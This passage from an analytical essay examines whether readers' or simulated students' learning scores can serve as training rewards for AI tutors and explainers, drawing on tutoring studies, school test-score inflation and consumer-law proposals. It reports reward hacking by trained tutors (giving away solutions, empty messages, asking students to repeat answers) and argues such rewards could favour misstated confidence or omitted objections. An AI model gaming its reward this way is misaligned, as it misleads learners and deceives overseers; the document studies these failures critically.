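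The stand-in would also need regular updates, because training changes the texts it has to judge. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) found this in a different setting, where one model proposed ways to train other models and a second model predicted how well those proposals would work. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement between the proposals' predicted and real advantages fell from 0.69 to −0.42 during training, so the predictor tended to give higher scores to worse proposals. Updating it with new measured results kept the agreement positive. Updating a stand-in for readers would mean collecting new human predictions throughout training.

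### Does this reward favour honesty?

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to a claim. Because the scoring rule is proper, the model's expected reward under that probability is highest if the reader also ends up 70% sure. If readers take stated confidence at face value, the model can achieve this by stating "70%". This is an advantage over training on users' approval, which can reward a convincing mistake.

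But the argument is about what the reader ends up believing, and the model is rewarded for whatever output leads to that belief. If readers distrust AI and move only halfway from 50% to the probability it gives, a model whose own estimate is 70% gets the highest reward by outputting "90%". A reader who takes that figure literally will be overconfident.

In the blood cell experiment, people's calibration improved only when the AI understated its certainty. A reward based on their later test without AI would have favoured this misleading understatement. If people had answered with the AI's help, the reward might have favoured exaggeration instead, since *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites evidence that exaggerating an AI's certainty can make people's assisted decisions more accurate. The paper argues that neither result justifies secretly misreporting how sure a model is.

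The reward can also favour leaving out reasons. "Heat pumps work at −5 °C, and I am 99% sure" may make a trusting reader 99% sure without understanding why. A full explanation can't score much higher, and it will score lower if it confuses some readers. Shu and colleagues also subtract points for length, which further discourages explanation.

A model may also increase its reward by hiding valid objections. Say it is 90% sure that a heat pump would suit a particular house, despite poor insulation. If mentioning the insulation lowers readers' probability to 60%, because they give it too much weight, the model gets a higher reward by leaving it out. The readers' probability will then be more accurate, but they won't know that they should insulate the house.

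A false explanation earns full reward if it leads the reader to a true belief. A reader who believes that heat pumps work in frost because the compressor burns gas will still answer the question about −5 °C correctly. To catch this, the developer could also ask readers how likely it is that a heat pump burns gas, or that the outdoor coil would take in heat if the refrigerant were at +2 °C. The model would then have to lead readers to the right answers to those questions too, but it could do so by stating each answer without explaining the mechanism that connects them.

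## Can simulated readers' test scores be used as a training reward?

A language model can also take a whole test in a person's place. This *simulated reader* reads a text or receives tutoring and then answers the test questions. Its score becomes the reward for the model that wrote the text or did the tutoring.

Training needs far more of these tests than people could take. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained mathematics tutors in runs of about 100 updates. Each update used 256 tutoring dialogues, and after every dialogue a simulated student tried a test problem 16 times. Each run therefore included about 410,000 attempts and took 10 to 12 hours. If a different person went through each dialogue and took the test once, spending 20 minutes and being paid $8 an hour, a run would cost about $68,000. The paper reports seven runs.

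A large company could pay for that, but a person who has finished one dialogue can't go back to what they knew before it. The researchers compared 16 dialogues about each problem, and the simulated student started each one in exactly the same state.

### Making a model read like a student

A language model makes a poor beginner because it knows too much. To find out how real readers answer, *KnowledgeGain* started with 30 undergraduates in science and engineering and 30 research topics. The students answered six questions on a topic, read about it, and answered the same questions again without looking back. Two questions were true-or-false, two asked for facts and two required an inference, and all six had an "I do not know" option. Depending on the topic, a student read the abstract of the research paper, a news article about it, or a post or thread on X:

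| | Right before | Right after | Gain in points | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 22% | 80% | 59 | 168 seconds |
| Abstract | 21% | 75% | 54 | 92 seconds |
| Post or thread | 22% | 49% | 27 | 36 seconds |

Readers learned much more from the news articles and abstracts than from the posts, and the articles and abstracts did not differ significantly from each other. But the questions came from the abstracts, so a post that left out most of the abstract would have scored badly even if it explained the rest well.

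The researchers then used prompts to turn GPT-4o mini into a simulated reader, adding four features one at a time:

- It plays one of five personas, in the same proportions as among the students. The "heavy abstainer" (8 in 30) says "I do not know" unless the answer is obvious. The "overconfident misreader" (4 in 30) skims and mixes up a key detail.
- It writes a short summary of what it remembers from the article, then answers from the summary alone.
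- It may answer "I do not know".
- It states a probability for each option, and a program draws the answer at random using those probabilities.

The features brought its answers closer to the students':

| | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| With personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| And a memory summary | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| And an "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
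| And stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |

Telling the model to act like a particular kind of student made almost no difference by itself. Even when such prompts lower a model's score, its mistakes may not be realistic. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes research in which models told to perform worse did so, but did not reliably make the errors that learners make.

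The simulated reader's final totals are close to the students' totals partly because the researchers had tuned it to these same students' answers. Totals can also match when the students and the simulated reader get different questions right. On a two-question test, if students get only the first question right and the simulated reader gets only the second, both score 50%. The correlation between simulated and real gains was only 0.26.

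### Did people learn more from the selected articles?

The researchers used the simulated score to select training examples, not as a direct reward. They had a language model write several news articles about each of 2,747 abstracts, kept articles that raised simulated readers' test scores, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on them. This is a cautious use of the score because the model is trained to imitate existing articles, not to find new ways to score higher.

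*KnowledgeGain* did measure human learning, at least immediately after reading. People recruited online read articles by the trained model and by the strongest baseline, which was the same small model with instructions to write a draft and then revise it. There were 640 readings across 20 topics:

| | Baseline | Trained model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | |
| Right after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | 0.032 |
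| Raw gain in points | 44.6 | 45.7 | 0.695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.048 |

The evidence for better learning is thin. Raw gain barely changed, and normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that readers achieved, only just reached statistical significance. Normalised gain was averaged over individuals, so one more right answer out of six counts as 1.0 for someone who started with five right, but only 0.17 for someone who started with none. The rise is 0.058 by this method, but about 0.04 when calculated from the group averages. Although the learning gains were small, people chose the new articles over the baseline's in 87% of direct comparisons.

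The study also can't show that the improvement came from selecting articles with a simulated reader. Training on another model's articles might have improved the small model without any selection. The researchers did train a version on unselected articles, but they tested it only on simulated readers, who gained 0.149 from its articles and 0.168 from those of the version trained on selected articles. Isolating the effect of selection would have required people to read articles from both versions.

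The simulated reader correctly predicted that people would gain more from the trained model overall, but it predicted poorly on which topics they would gain more. Noise in the human results may explain some of this mismatch. If the 640 readings were spread evenly, each article had 16 readers. If individual normalised gains have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two articles' mean gains then has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/16) = 0.11, almost twice the average improvement. Even a perfect simulated reader would have matched such noisy results only loosely.

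The researchers also warn that using the score as a direct reward could lead a model to exploit the simulated reader's quirks.

### Testing the student without the tutor's words

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did use a simulated student's score as a direct reward. Their method, which later work calls TutorRL, trained a small model to tutor another, Llama 3.1 8B, on mathematics problems that Llama could solve only some of the time. After the dialogue, Llama tried the same problem again several times, with everything the tutor had written still in view. The reward was

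reward = share of attempts that were right − λ if a judge model rejected the tutoring

The judge models rejected tutoring that gave away the solution or was unhelpful. The size of the penalty, λ, made a great difference:

| Penalty λ | Rise in share of attempts right | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
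| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for giving away the solution, the tutor nearly always did so, because the student could copy it. The penalty conflicts with the reward for the student's success, so the developer has to decide how much of that success to give up for better tutoring.

Macina and colleagues tried to remove this conflict by changing the test. Their paper's title refers to the problem that too little help from a tutor leaves a student stuck, while too much does the work for them. The student has to solve a new variant of the problem, which makes it a test of near transfer. For example, after a dialogue about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the student has to find the sum for 34,034. A program also replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student can see only what it wrote. The equivalent for heat pumps would be to ask the reader about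 a refrigerator and let them see only their own notes.

p₀ is the share of 16 attempts at the variant that the student gets right before the dialogue, and p₁ is the share afterwards. If the student improved, G is the normalised gain, (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀). If not, G is p₁ − p₀.

The tutor also has to follow two rules, which a judge model checks. Everything it states must be correct, and it must not hand over the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything. Then

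reward = G × E if the tutor followed both rules and G is positive

reward = G if the tutor followed both rules and G is zero or negative

reward = −0.2 if the tutor broke either rule

E is a factor between 0 and 1 that discourages wordiness. It falls below 1 when the tutor uses more than 150 tokens (words or parts of words) in a message or more than 512 in the private reasoning before it.

Suppose the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 10 of 16 afterwards. Then G = (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.5. A concise tutor that followed the rules would get a reward of 0.5. If the tutor's messages were all 300 tokens long, E would be 0.5 and the reward would be 0.25. If the tutor handed over the solution, the reward would be −0.2, however much the student had improved.

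### Why the tutor still gave away solutions

Hiding the tutor's words did not stop it from handing over solutions. Macina and colleagues trained versions of their smallest tutor with parts of the method removed:

| Training | Simulated gain | Dialogues that handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two rules | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem, not a variant | 0.23 | 47% |

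(A version that left the tutor's words visible is hard to compare, because 40% of its dialogues ran out of space before they had finished.)

Without the rules, giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either. Language models tend to give answers because of their earlier training, and a new reward changes only the behaviour that affects it, so this reward did not train the tutor to stop.

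Hiding the tutor's words also leaves a loophole, because the student's own messages remain visible. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it. Others sent empty messages and were rewarded for gains the student made alone. Those gains can be considerable, since one untrained tutor's messages were blank 70% of the time and its student still gained 0.10. The pre-test doesn't correct for this, because the student takes it without first working on a similar problem. A comparison group of simulated students who work through the first problem alone would show how much of the gain comes from tutoring.

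People can learn much less from a tutor that gives answers than from one that gives hints. In the Turkish school experiment, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam than those whose chatbot gave hints. Macina and colleagues' simulated student, however, gained about 0.24 whether it had worked out the solution or copied it. This is probably because having help available doesn't reduce its effort, and everything it has written stays in its input, so nothing is forgotten. Rewarding a tutor for that score would therefore not discourage the harm seen in Turkey, and the researchers had to add a rule against giving answers.

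The tutor learned some promising habits that no rule required. In the largest version, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves. But it stopped setting independent work. The benefits of such work appear over several problems, and each dialogue covered only one.

Both teams measured learning only in simulated students. Macina and colleagues also checked their tutors on dialogues in which human teachers taught students simulated by a language model. A scoring model rated the largest tutor's message above the teacher's in 89% of cases. Such a score measures whether a message looks like good teaching, not whether anyone learned from it. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used that kind of score as the reward. Its tutor was trained with simulated students, but the reward came from a judge model's ratings of the dialogues, not from test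 results.

### Simulators trained on real learners

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their simulators on learners' records instead of relying on prompts. They covered chess, English as a second language and mathematics. For chess, they first trained a small model on 100,000 records from 100 online players to teach it what players have in common. They then made a copy for each of 30 other players and trained it on 1,000 of that player's records. For the other subjects, the second stage used only 73 records per English learner and 153 per mathematics student.

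They gave each simulator two scores. *Fidelity* is how well it reproduces what the learner did without help, such as the move a player chose. *Responsiveness* is how often it switches from the learner's wrong answer to the correct one after reading a tutor's guidance. For comparison, they prompted GPT-5.4 to play the same learners:

| | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
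|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The large difference in chess fidelity is misleading because StudentSim's prompt included a list of likely moves and GPT-5.4's did not. The list came from Maia2, a program that predicts how people of a given rating will play. Maia2 alone reaches a fidelity of 0.45, so the improvement from 0.45 to 0.51 is a better measure of what the new training added.

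In mathematics, the simulator had to pick the learner's answer from four options. The learners answered correctly 70.6% of the time, so a program that always picked the correct answer would have scored 0.71, more than StudentSim. It would be useless as a simulated learner because it would never make a mistake. Researchers should therefore report fidelity separately for the questions that learners got wrong.

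### A student who takes every hint

The responsiveness score has a more serious problem, because it assumes that a learner should always reach the correct answer. A simulator scores highest by following every piece of guidance, which no real student does.

The records can't show how often real learners would have followed the guidance. For chess and mathematics, language models wrote the guidance afterwards, so the learners never saw it. For English, the corrections came from real teachers, but the simulator had to reproduce the teacher's correction, not what the learner wrote next. In all three subjects, the examples used to train responsiveness end with the correct answer, so the simulators had no examples of learners who read an explanation and remained confused.

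The chess results differ greatly by type of guidance:

| What the tutor does | StudentSim | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the mistake and gives the better move | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Compares the move with stronger ones | 95.8% | 77.0% |
| Describes a plan | 90.8% | 62.2% |
| Asks guiding questions | 76.5% | 51.7% |

If real players would find the best move half the time after guiding questions, GPT-5.4 would be almost exactly right and StudentSim would be much too easy to teach, even though StudentSim has the higher score. Nobody knows the true figure, but researchers could find it by giving real players the same hints and recording their next moves.

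Yang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that training a tutor requires a signal of whether its guidance led towards the right answer, and a simulator that ignores guidance can't provide one. They add that collecting real learners' replies to every hint would be expensive, and that future datasets could include them. But a simulator that almost always succeeds also provides little signal. If the tutor names the move, the simulated student plays it 99.6% of the time, so a good explanation can get hardly any more reward than a bad one.

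The scores also favour telling over asking. A tutor rewarded only for the student's next move in the same position would do best by naming the move, as TutorRL's tutor did when it had no penalty. When Yang and colleagues trained a chess tutor, they avoided this by multiplying the reward for a better move by two other scores, one for asking questions in a Socratic style and one for describing the board correctly. Eight competitive players then rated the tutors' explanations without knowing which tutor had written them:

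| Source of the reward | No severe factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

This comparison can't establish that StudentSim is a better simulated student, because the reward using GPT-5.4 lacked the scores for style and accuracy. Those scores correspond closely to two of the three things the players judged, since the student they had in mind preferred Socratic teaching. Yang and colleagues reply that both scores require reading the simulated student's internal workings, and GPT-5.4's are not accessible. But the style score imitates a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which the researchers could have applied directly to any tutor's text.

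The players only judged explanations, so the study did not measure human learning. Yang and colleagues leave that to a later trial.

### What would show that the gains carry over to people?

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that only 10 measured human learning, while 14 used simulated students. Just one measured transfer or what people remembered later. Many of the 78 studies that didn't measure human learning had other aims, such as improving a grader.

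Adak and colleagues argue that a simulated student must make realistic mistakes, perform at the right level and respond realistically to different kinds of teaching. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a simulation's validity depends on specifying what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes. For a training reward, the response to teaching matters most, because a simulator could correctly predict which questions people find hard and still be wrong about which explanation would help them.

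To test this directly, researchers could collect 20 explanations of heat pumps that deliberately differ in whether they explain the mechanism or only state the answers, and in whether they come from a tutor trained with a rule against handing over solutions or one trained without it. They would randomly assign 800 people to the explanations, 40 to each, and test them without AI. They would then check whether the explanations that taught people most also produced the largest gains in simulated readers. Participants' pay would total about $2,100, based on the earlier cost estimates for a multiple-choice test and 15 minutes of learning.

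They should not expect a perfect correlation. With 40 people per explanation, each average has a standard error of 1/√40 = 0.16 standard deviations. If the explanations' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, even a perfect simulator would have an expected correlation of about

√(0.2² / (0.2² + 0.16²)) = 0.78

A result near 0.78 would therefore be excellent, while one near zero would mean the simulated score was useless for choosing between these explanations.

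To show that training on simulated readers' scores helps people learn, researchers would need to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward or training examples depend on the simulated reader, then compare what people learn from each. A good correlation between simulated and human scores before training would not be enough. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per copy. If the aim is lasting knowledge, the study would need a delayed test.

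Researchers should also repeat the comparison with people at several points during training. If simulated readers' gains keep rising after people's gains have levelled off, further training is raising the score without improving people's understanding.

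## What happens to a measure once it is rewarded, and who chooses the questions?

A score based on real people can also keep rising after their understanding has stopped improving. The best evidence comes from schools, because many governments reward or punish them for their pupils' test results.

Two laws from the 1970s describe the problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually simplified to "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." Donald Campbell, who also helped catalogue the research designs described earlier, proposed *Campbell's law*: the more that decisions depend on a number, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more their efforts will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. So a school that drills its pupils for a test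 may get a misleading score and also teach them less mathematics.

### Two tests of one subject

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor American school district that they had promised not to name. The district published each school's results on a commercial multiple-choice test, and in 1987 it switched to a different one. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. These are the median schools' mathematics scores, in years of schooling:

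| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.25 | |
| 1987 | | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 | 4.3 |

An average American pupil would have scored 3.7, and 0.1 represents one month of school. Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, partly because its norms were tougher, and then recovered. But pupils in 1990 scored about four months lower on the old test than pupils in 1986 had. Pupils had therefore mostly improved at the new test rather than at mathematics in general. Reading scores fell by eight months with the new test and hardly recovered.

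Other pupils took one of two further tests. The first had new questions of the same kind as the district's test, and scores were within a month of the official ones. The second covered the same content with other kinds of question, including open-ended ones. Scores on it were seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading, even after the researchers adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts. This suggests that pupils had learned to answer a particular kind of question rather than memorised particular questions.

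Reading Rockets, a website on teaching children to read, describes a district that relied heavily on drilling, where 83% of pupils chose the right answer to "87 − 24 =" but only 66% could answer "Subtract 24 from 87" without options to choose from. Guessing explains some of this difference. If 66% of pupils could do the subtraction and the rest guessed among four options, about 75% would get the multiple-choice question right.

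Texas replaced its test questions every year. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state test, which pupils had to pass to graduate, with a national test that had no consequences for pupils or teachers. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.14 on the national one. In mathematics, Texas fourth-graders improved more than the rest of the country on the national test, but much less than they did on the state test. Klein and colleagues think a plausible reason is that each year's questions looked much like the last year's, and many schools spent a lot of time practising them.

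Not everyone accepts this evidence. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts the study with a more favourable one by another team at the same research organisation. But that team compared Texas with other states on the national test, so its results don't explain why the two tests disagreed. *Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence for inflated scores "less than abundant" and objects that the 1991 study named neither its district nor its tests. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't check the study, but there is now more evidence. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which gains on state tests were two to six times as large as those on the national test.

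### Effort moves to what the test samples

A test can ask about only a small part of a subject. Suppose there are 100 things worth knowing about heat pumps, a chatbot has time to teach 30 of them, and a quiz asks about 10. If the chatbot can't predict the questions, its readers will get about 3 out of 10, which matches the 30% of the subject they know. If it can predict them, it will teach those 10 things and 20 others. Readers will then get 10 out of 10, although they still know only 30% of the subject.

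Teaching to a test does no harm if the test covers everything that matters. Someone who has to know the maximum dose of a painkiller loses nothing by being taught that number. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, note that aligning lessons with a test could even improve them if the test and the standards behind it are good. Teaching to a test does harm when the tester treats a few predictable questions as a sample of a much larger body of knowledge.

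Hiding the questions from a chatbot during training is not enough to stop it from learning what they cover. It still gets a higher reward whenever it happens to cover material on the quiz, so over thousands of updates it will learn what to include. New questions of the same kind don't solve this either, as Texas found. Even a transfer problem stops testing transfer if it is always about refrigerators, because the chatbot will learn to end every explanation of heat pumps with a paragraph on refrigerators.

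The tester therefore has to vary the kind of question, and can keep some kinds, called *audit questions*, out of the reward. If scores rise on the rewarded questions but not on the audit questions, the chatbot is probably coaching. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues give an example from geometry. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually involve triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5 or 5, 12 and 13, so some teachers have pupils memorise those numbers. An audit question would use a triangle whose sides aren't all whole numbers and let pupils use a calculator.

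Researchers tried audit questions in New York's mathematics tests, where they already knew that scores were inflated. In many trials, pupils whom schools had most reason to coach, such as those just short of the pass mark the year before, did relatively worse on the audit questions. Some other trials found no such effect, though the design made one hard to detect. Audit questions are therefore promising, but a tester who finds no effect can't assume that there was no coaching.

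A delayed test gives little protection against coaching. It detects gains that disappear within days, but the score inflation in schools built up over years of lessons, and pupils can remember a drilled answer for a long time.

### Phrases, hedges and trust

If a chatbot is rewarded based on graded explanations, it can supply phrases that graders like. Marking each causal link separately and having people check a sample, as described earlier, both make this harder. The checkers need enough time, or they too may accept convincing but wrong answers, as happened in the experiment on training with human feedback.

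The graders should have no stake in the result. Andrews (2016) reports in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* that New York teachers marking high school exit exams raised the scores of 40% of the students who had fallen just short of passing. Similarly, an AI company should not be the only judge of what its users understood.

If readers state probabilities, a chatbot can raise its reward by teaching them to hedge. Suppose readers judge 70% of statements correctly but are always 95% sure. Their average Brier loss is

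0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27

A chatbot that only persuades them to be 70% sure of everything reduces this to

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Teaching facts would reduce the Brier score by the same amount if it raised the share of right answers from 70% to 77% while readers stayed 95% sure. The lesson in caution has some value because these readers were overconfident, but they know no more about heat pumps than before. Reporting the share of right answers alongside the Brier score shows the difference, as accuracy did in the blood cell experiment.

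Readers can also come to trust a chatbot enough to believe its conclusions without following its reasons. Inference questions help if the chatbot hasn't already stated the answers, though testing simulated students on a new problem did not stop tutors from giving them solutions. A tester could also show readers ten new claims about heat pumps, supposedly from the same chatbot, and tell them that some are false. Readers who understand the mechanism should be able to reject the false ones. As in other true-or-false tests, about half the claims should be true.

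With simulated readers, all these defences depend on regular tests with people. Otherwise the audit questions show only what the simulated readers have learned.

### Two accurate texts, two winners

Even a test that nobody has gamed depends on someone's choice of questions. Imagine a government that pays households £5,000 towards a heat pump. Text A concentrates on how the grant affects emissions and heating bills. Text B concentrates on what it costs taxpayers and which households receive it. Both are accurate, and these are their readers' average scores:

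| | Questions on emissions and bills | Questions on costs and recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 90% | 40% |
| Text B | 50% | 70% |

If *w* is the share of questions on emissions and bills, the total scores are

text A = 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

text B = 50w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 20w

The texts tie when *w* is 3/7, or about 43%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, text A wins by 65% to 60%. If only 30% of the questions are about emissions and bills, text B wins by 64% to 55%. Both results are correct, but anyone who calls one text "better for understanding the policy" is making an assumption about which facts matter.

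An equal split is not neutral either, because it depends on how the subject is divided. Someone could divide it into emissions, bills, costs and recipients, or add a fifth topic that neither text covers, such as whether there are enough installers. The choice would matter less if one text scored higher on every topic, because no set of weights could then reverse the result. Evaluators should therefore report the scores for each topic before adding them up.

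The choice of questions has larger consequences when it is used to train a chatbot. If most questions are about emissions and bills, the chatbot will learn to spend more of each answer on those topics. Millions of people could then read much more about one side of the grant than the other, even if every sentence is true.

### Four ways to choose

Test makers usually ask experts to choose the questions. A national panel of educators and other specialists agreed on the framework for the national test that Klein and colleagues used. Experts know which facts are true and which mistakes are common, but somebody has to choose the experts. An energy engineer and an economist may agree on every fact about the heat pump grant and still write very different tests. Their expertise doesn't settle whether a voter should know more about emissions or about who receives the money.

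Readers could choose the questions themselves by saying, before they read, what they want to know. This respects their interests, but people can't ask about things they have never heard of. A homeowner may want to know about noise and not realise that insulation matters. This method treats what readers want to know beforehand as the right standard, even where they would have asked something else after learning more. If everyone takes the same test, someone must also decide how much weight to give an unusual interest.

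A third approach is to choose questions based on the decisions readers face, including a question if a different answer could change what the reader ought to do. This works well for someone choosing a heating system, who needs to know the running costs for their own house but not the history of compressors. As with scoring rules, the tester has to decide which decisions matter most. The approach is harder to apply to voters, because whether a fact should change someone's vote depends on what they care about. The cost to taxpayers may be decisive for one person and almost irrelevant to another.

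The fourth is to let people who disagree build a pool of questions together. Supporters and opponents of the grant could each propose 200 questions, remove any that both sides consider unfair, and have a program pick the test questions at random. Both sides should have to agree on each removal, because a side that could veto questions on its own could keep an inconvenient fact out of the test. A large pool also makes coaching harder. But someone still has to decide who takes part and how many questions each side may propose.

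Random draws also add noise. If half of a large pool is about emissions and bills, a single draw of ten questions will contain four or fewer on those topics about 38% of the time, and text B will then score higher even though text A does better on the whole pool. Giving each reader a separate draw solves this. The national test similarly gives each pupil only a sample of its questions, which lets it cover more of the subject.

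For a disputed policy, the fourth way seems best, because each side can at least see that its questions are in the pool. For a medicine or a bank account, the reader's decisions are usually a better guide to which questions to ask.

### Holding firms to what their customers understand

In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the law professor Lauren Willis proposed making firms responsible for whether their customers understand what they are buying. At present, the law mostly requires firms to disclose information, whether or not anyone understands it. Willis compares her approach to pollution rules that limit a factory's emissions but let the factory decide how to reduce them.

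Her main example is the fee a bank charges when a customer overdraws their account. An independent tester would question a random sample of customers who had just incurred the fee. At least 80% of them would need to have known, when they decided to make the payment, that the fee existed and how much it was. A bank that missed this target might have to refund some of the fees, while one that exceeded it might wait longer for its next test. Unlike the leaflet tests for medicines, this testing would measure what actual customers know in ordinary life and would continue for as long as the bank charged the fee.

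In a 2015 review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, James Grimmelmann suggested that courts could refuse to enforce any term that customers systematically misunderstand. Willis later looked for lessons in how American law already uses evidence of consumer confusion (*Customer Confusion Audits*, 2023).

One objection is that firms would game the tests. Willis notes that when regulators measured emissions at ground level, some firms built taller smokestacks. She suggests including questions about things the firm doesn't do, wording some questions so that "no" is the right answer, and interviewing a few customers in depth to check the test itself. She is less worried about firms publishing the answers, because customers would learn something by reading them. That is a good reply for an overdraft fee, where customers only need to know the answer, but it is much weaker for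 a pension, where a customer can memorise ten answers and still not see why putting everything into one company's shares is risky.

Firms might also turn away people who do badly on tests, including those who read poorly but would have benefited from the product. Willis replies that disclosure already favours people who read well, and that clearer fees would probably help poorer customers most. Both points are reasonable, but firms would still have an incentive to choose customers who are easy to inform. A third objection is that the rules could discourage innovation, because people need time to understand any new product. Willis would let firms meet a different standard at first, by showing that they sell the product only to people it suits.

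Willis's proposal still requires someone to choose the questions. If a firm sells personal data, for example, someone must decide whether customers need to know only that "third parties" will get it, or which ones. Willis accepts this, but points out that regulators already make such judgements whenever they decide what a firm must disclose. She would base the choice on how the customer uses the product. Someone who carries a balance on a credit card needs to know the interest rate, while someone who travels a lot and pays in full each month needs to know the charge for foreign purchases.

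Willis also doubts that understanding is always worth the effort. In her post for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015), she writes that many customers might rather have regulators keep bad products off the market than become experts on those products themselves. She still argues for trying the tests, to find out where informed choice is worth the trouble.

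A regulator could apply the same idea to AI companies, for example by questioning a random sample of users who had just asked a chatbot whether they could take two medicines together. A bank knows exactly which fees it charges, but people ask chatbots about almost anything, so the questions would be harder to choose. The regulator would have to start with a few subjects where mistakes are dangerous and there is little dispute about what a user needs to know.
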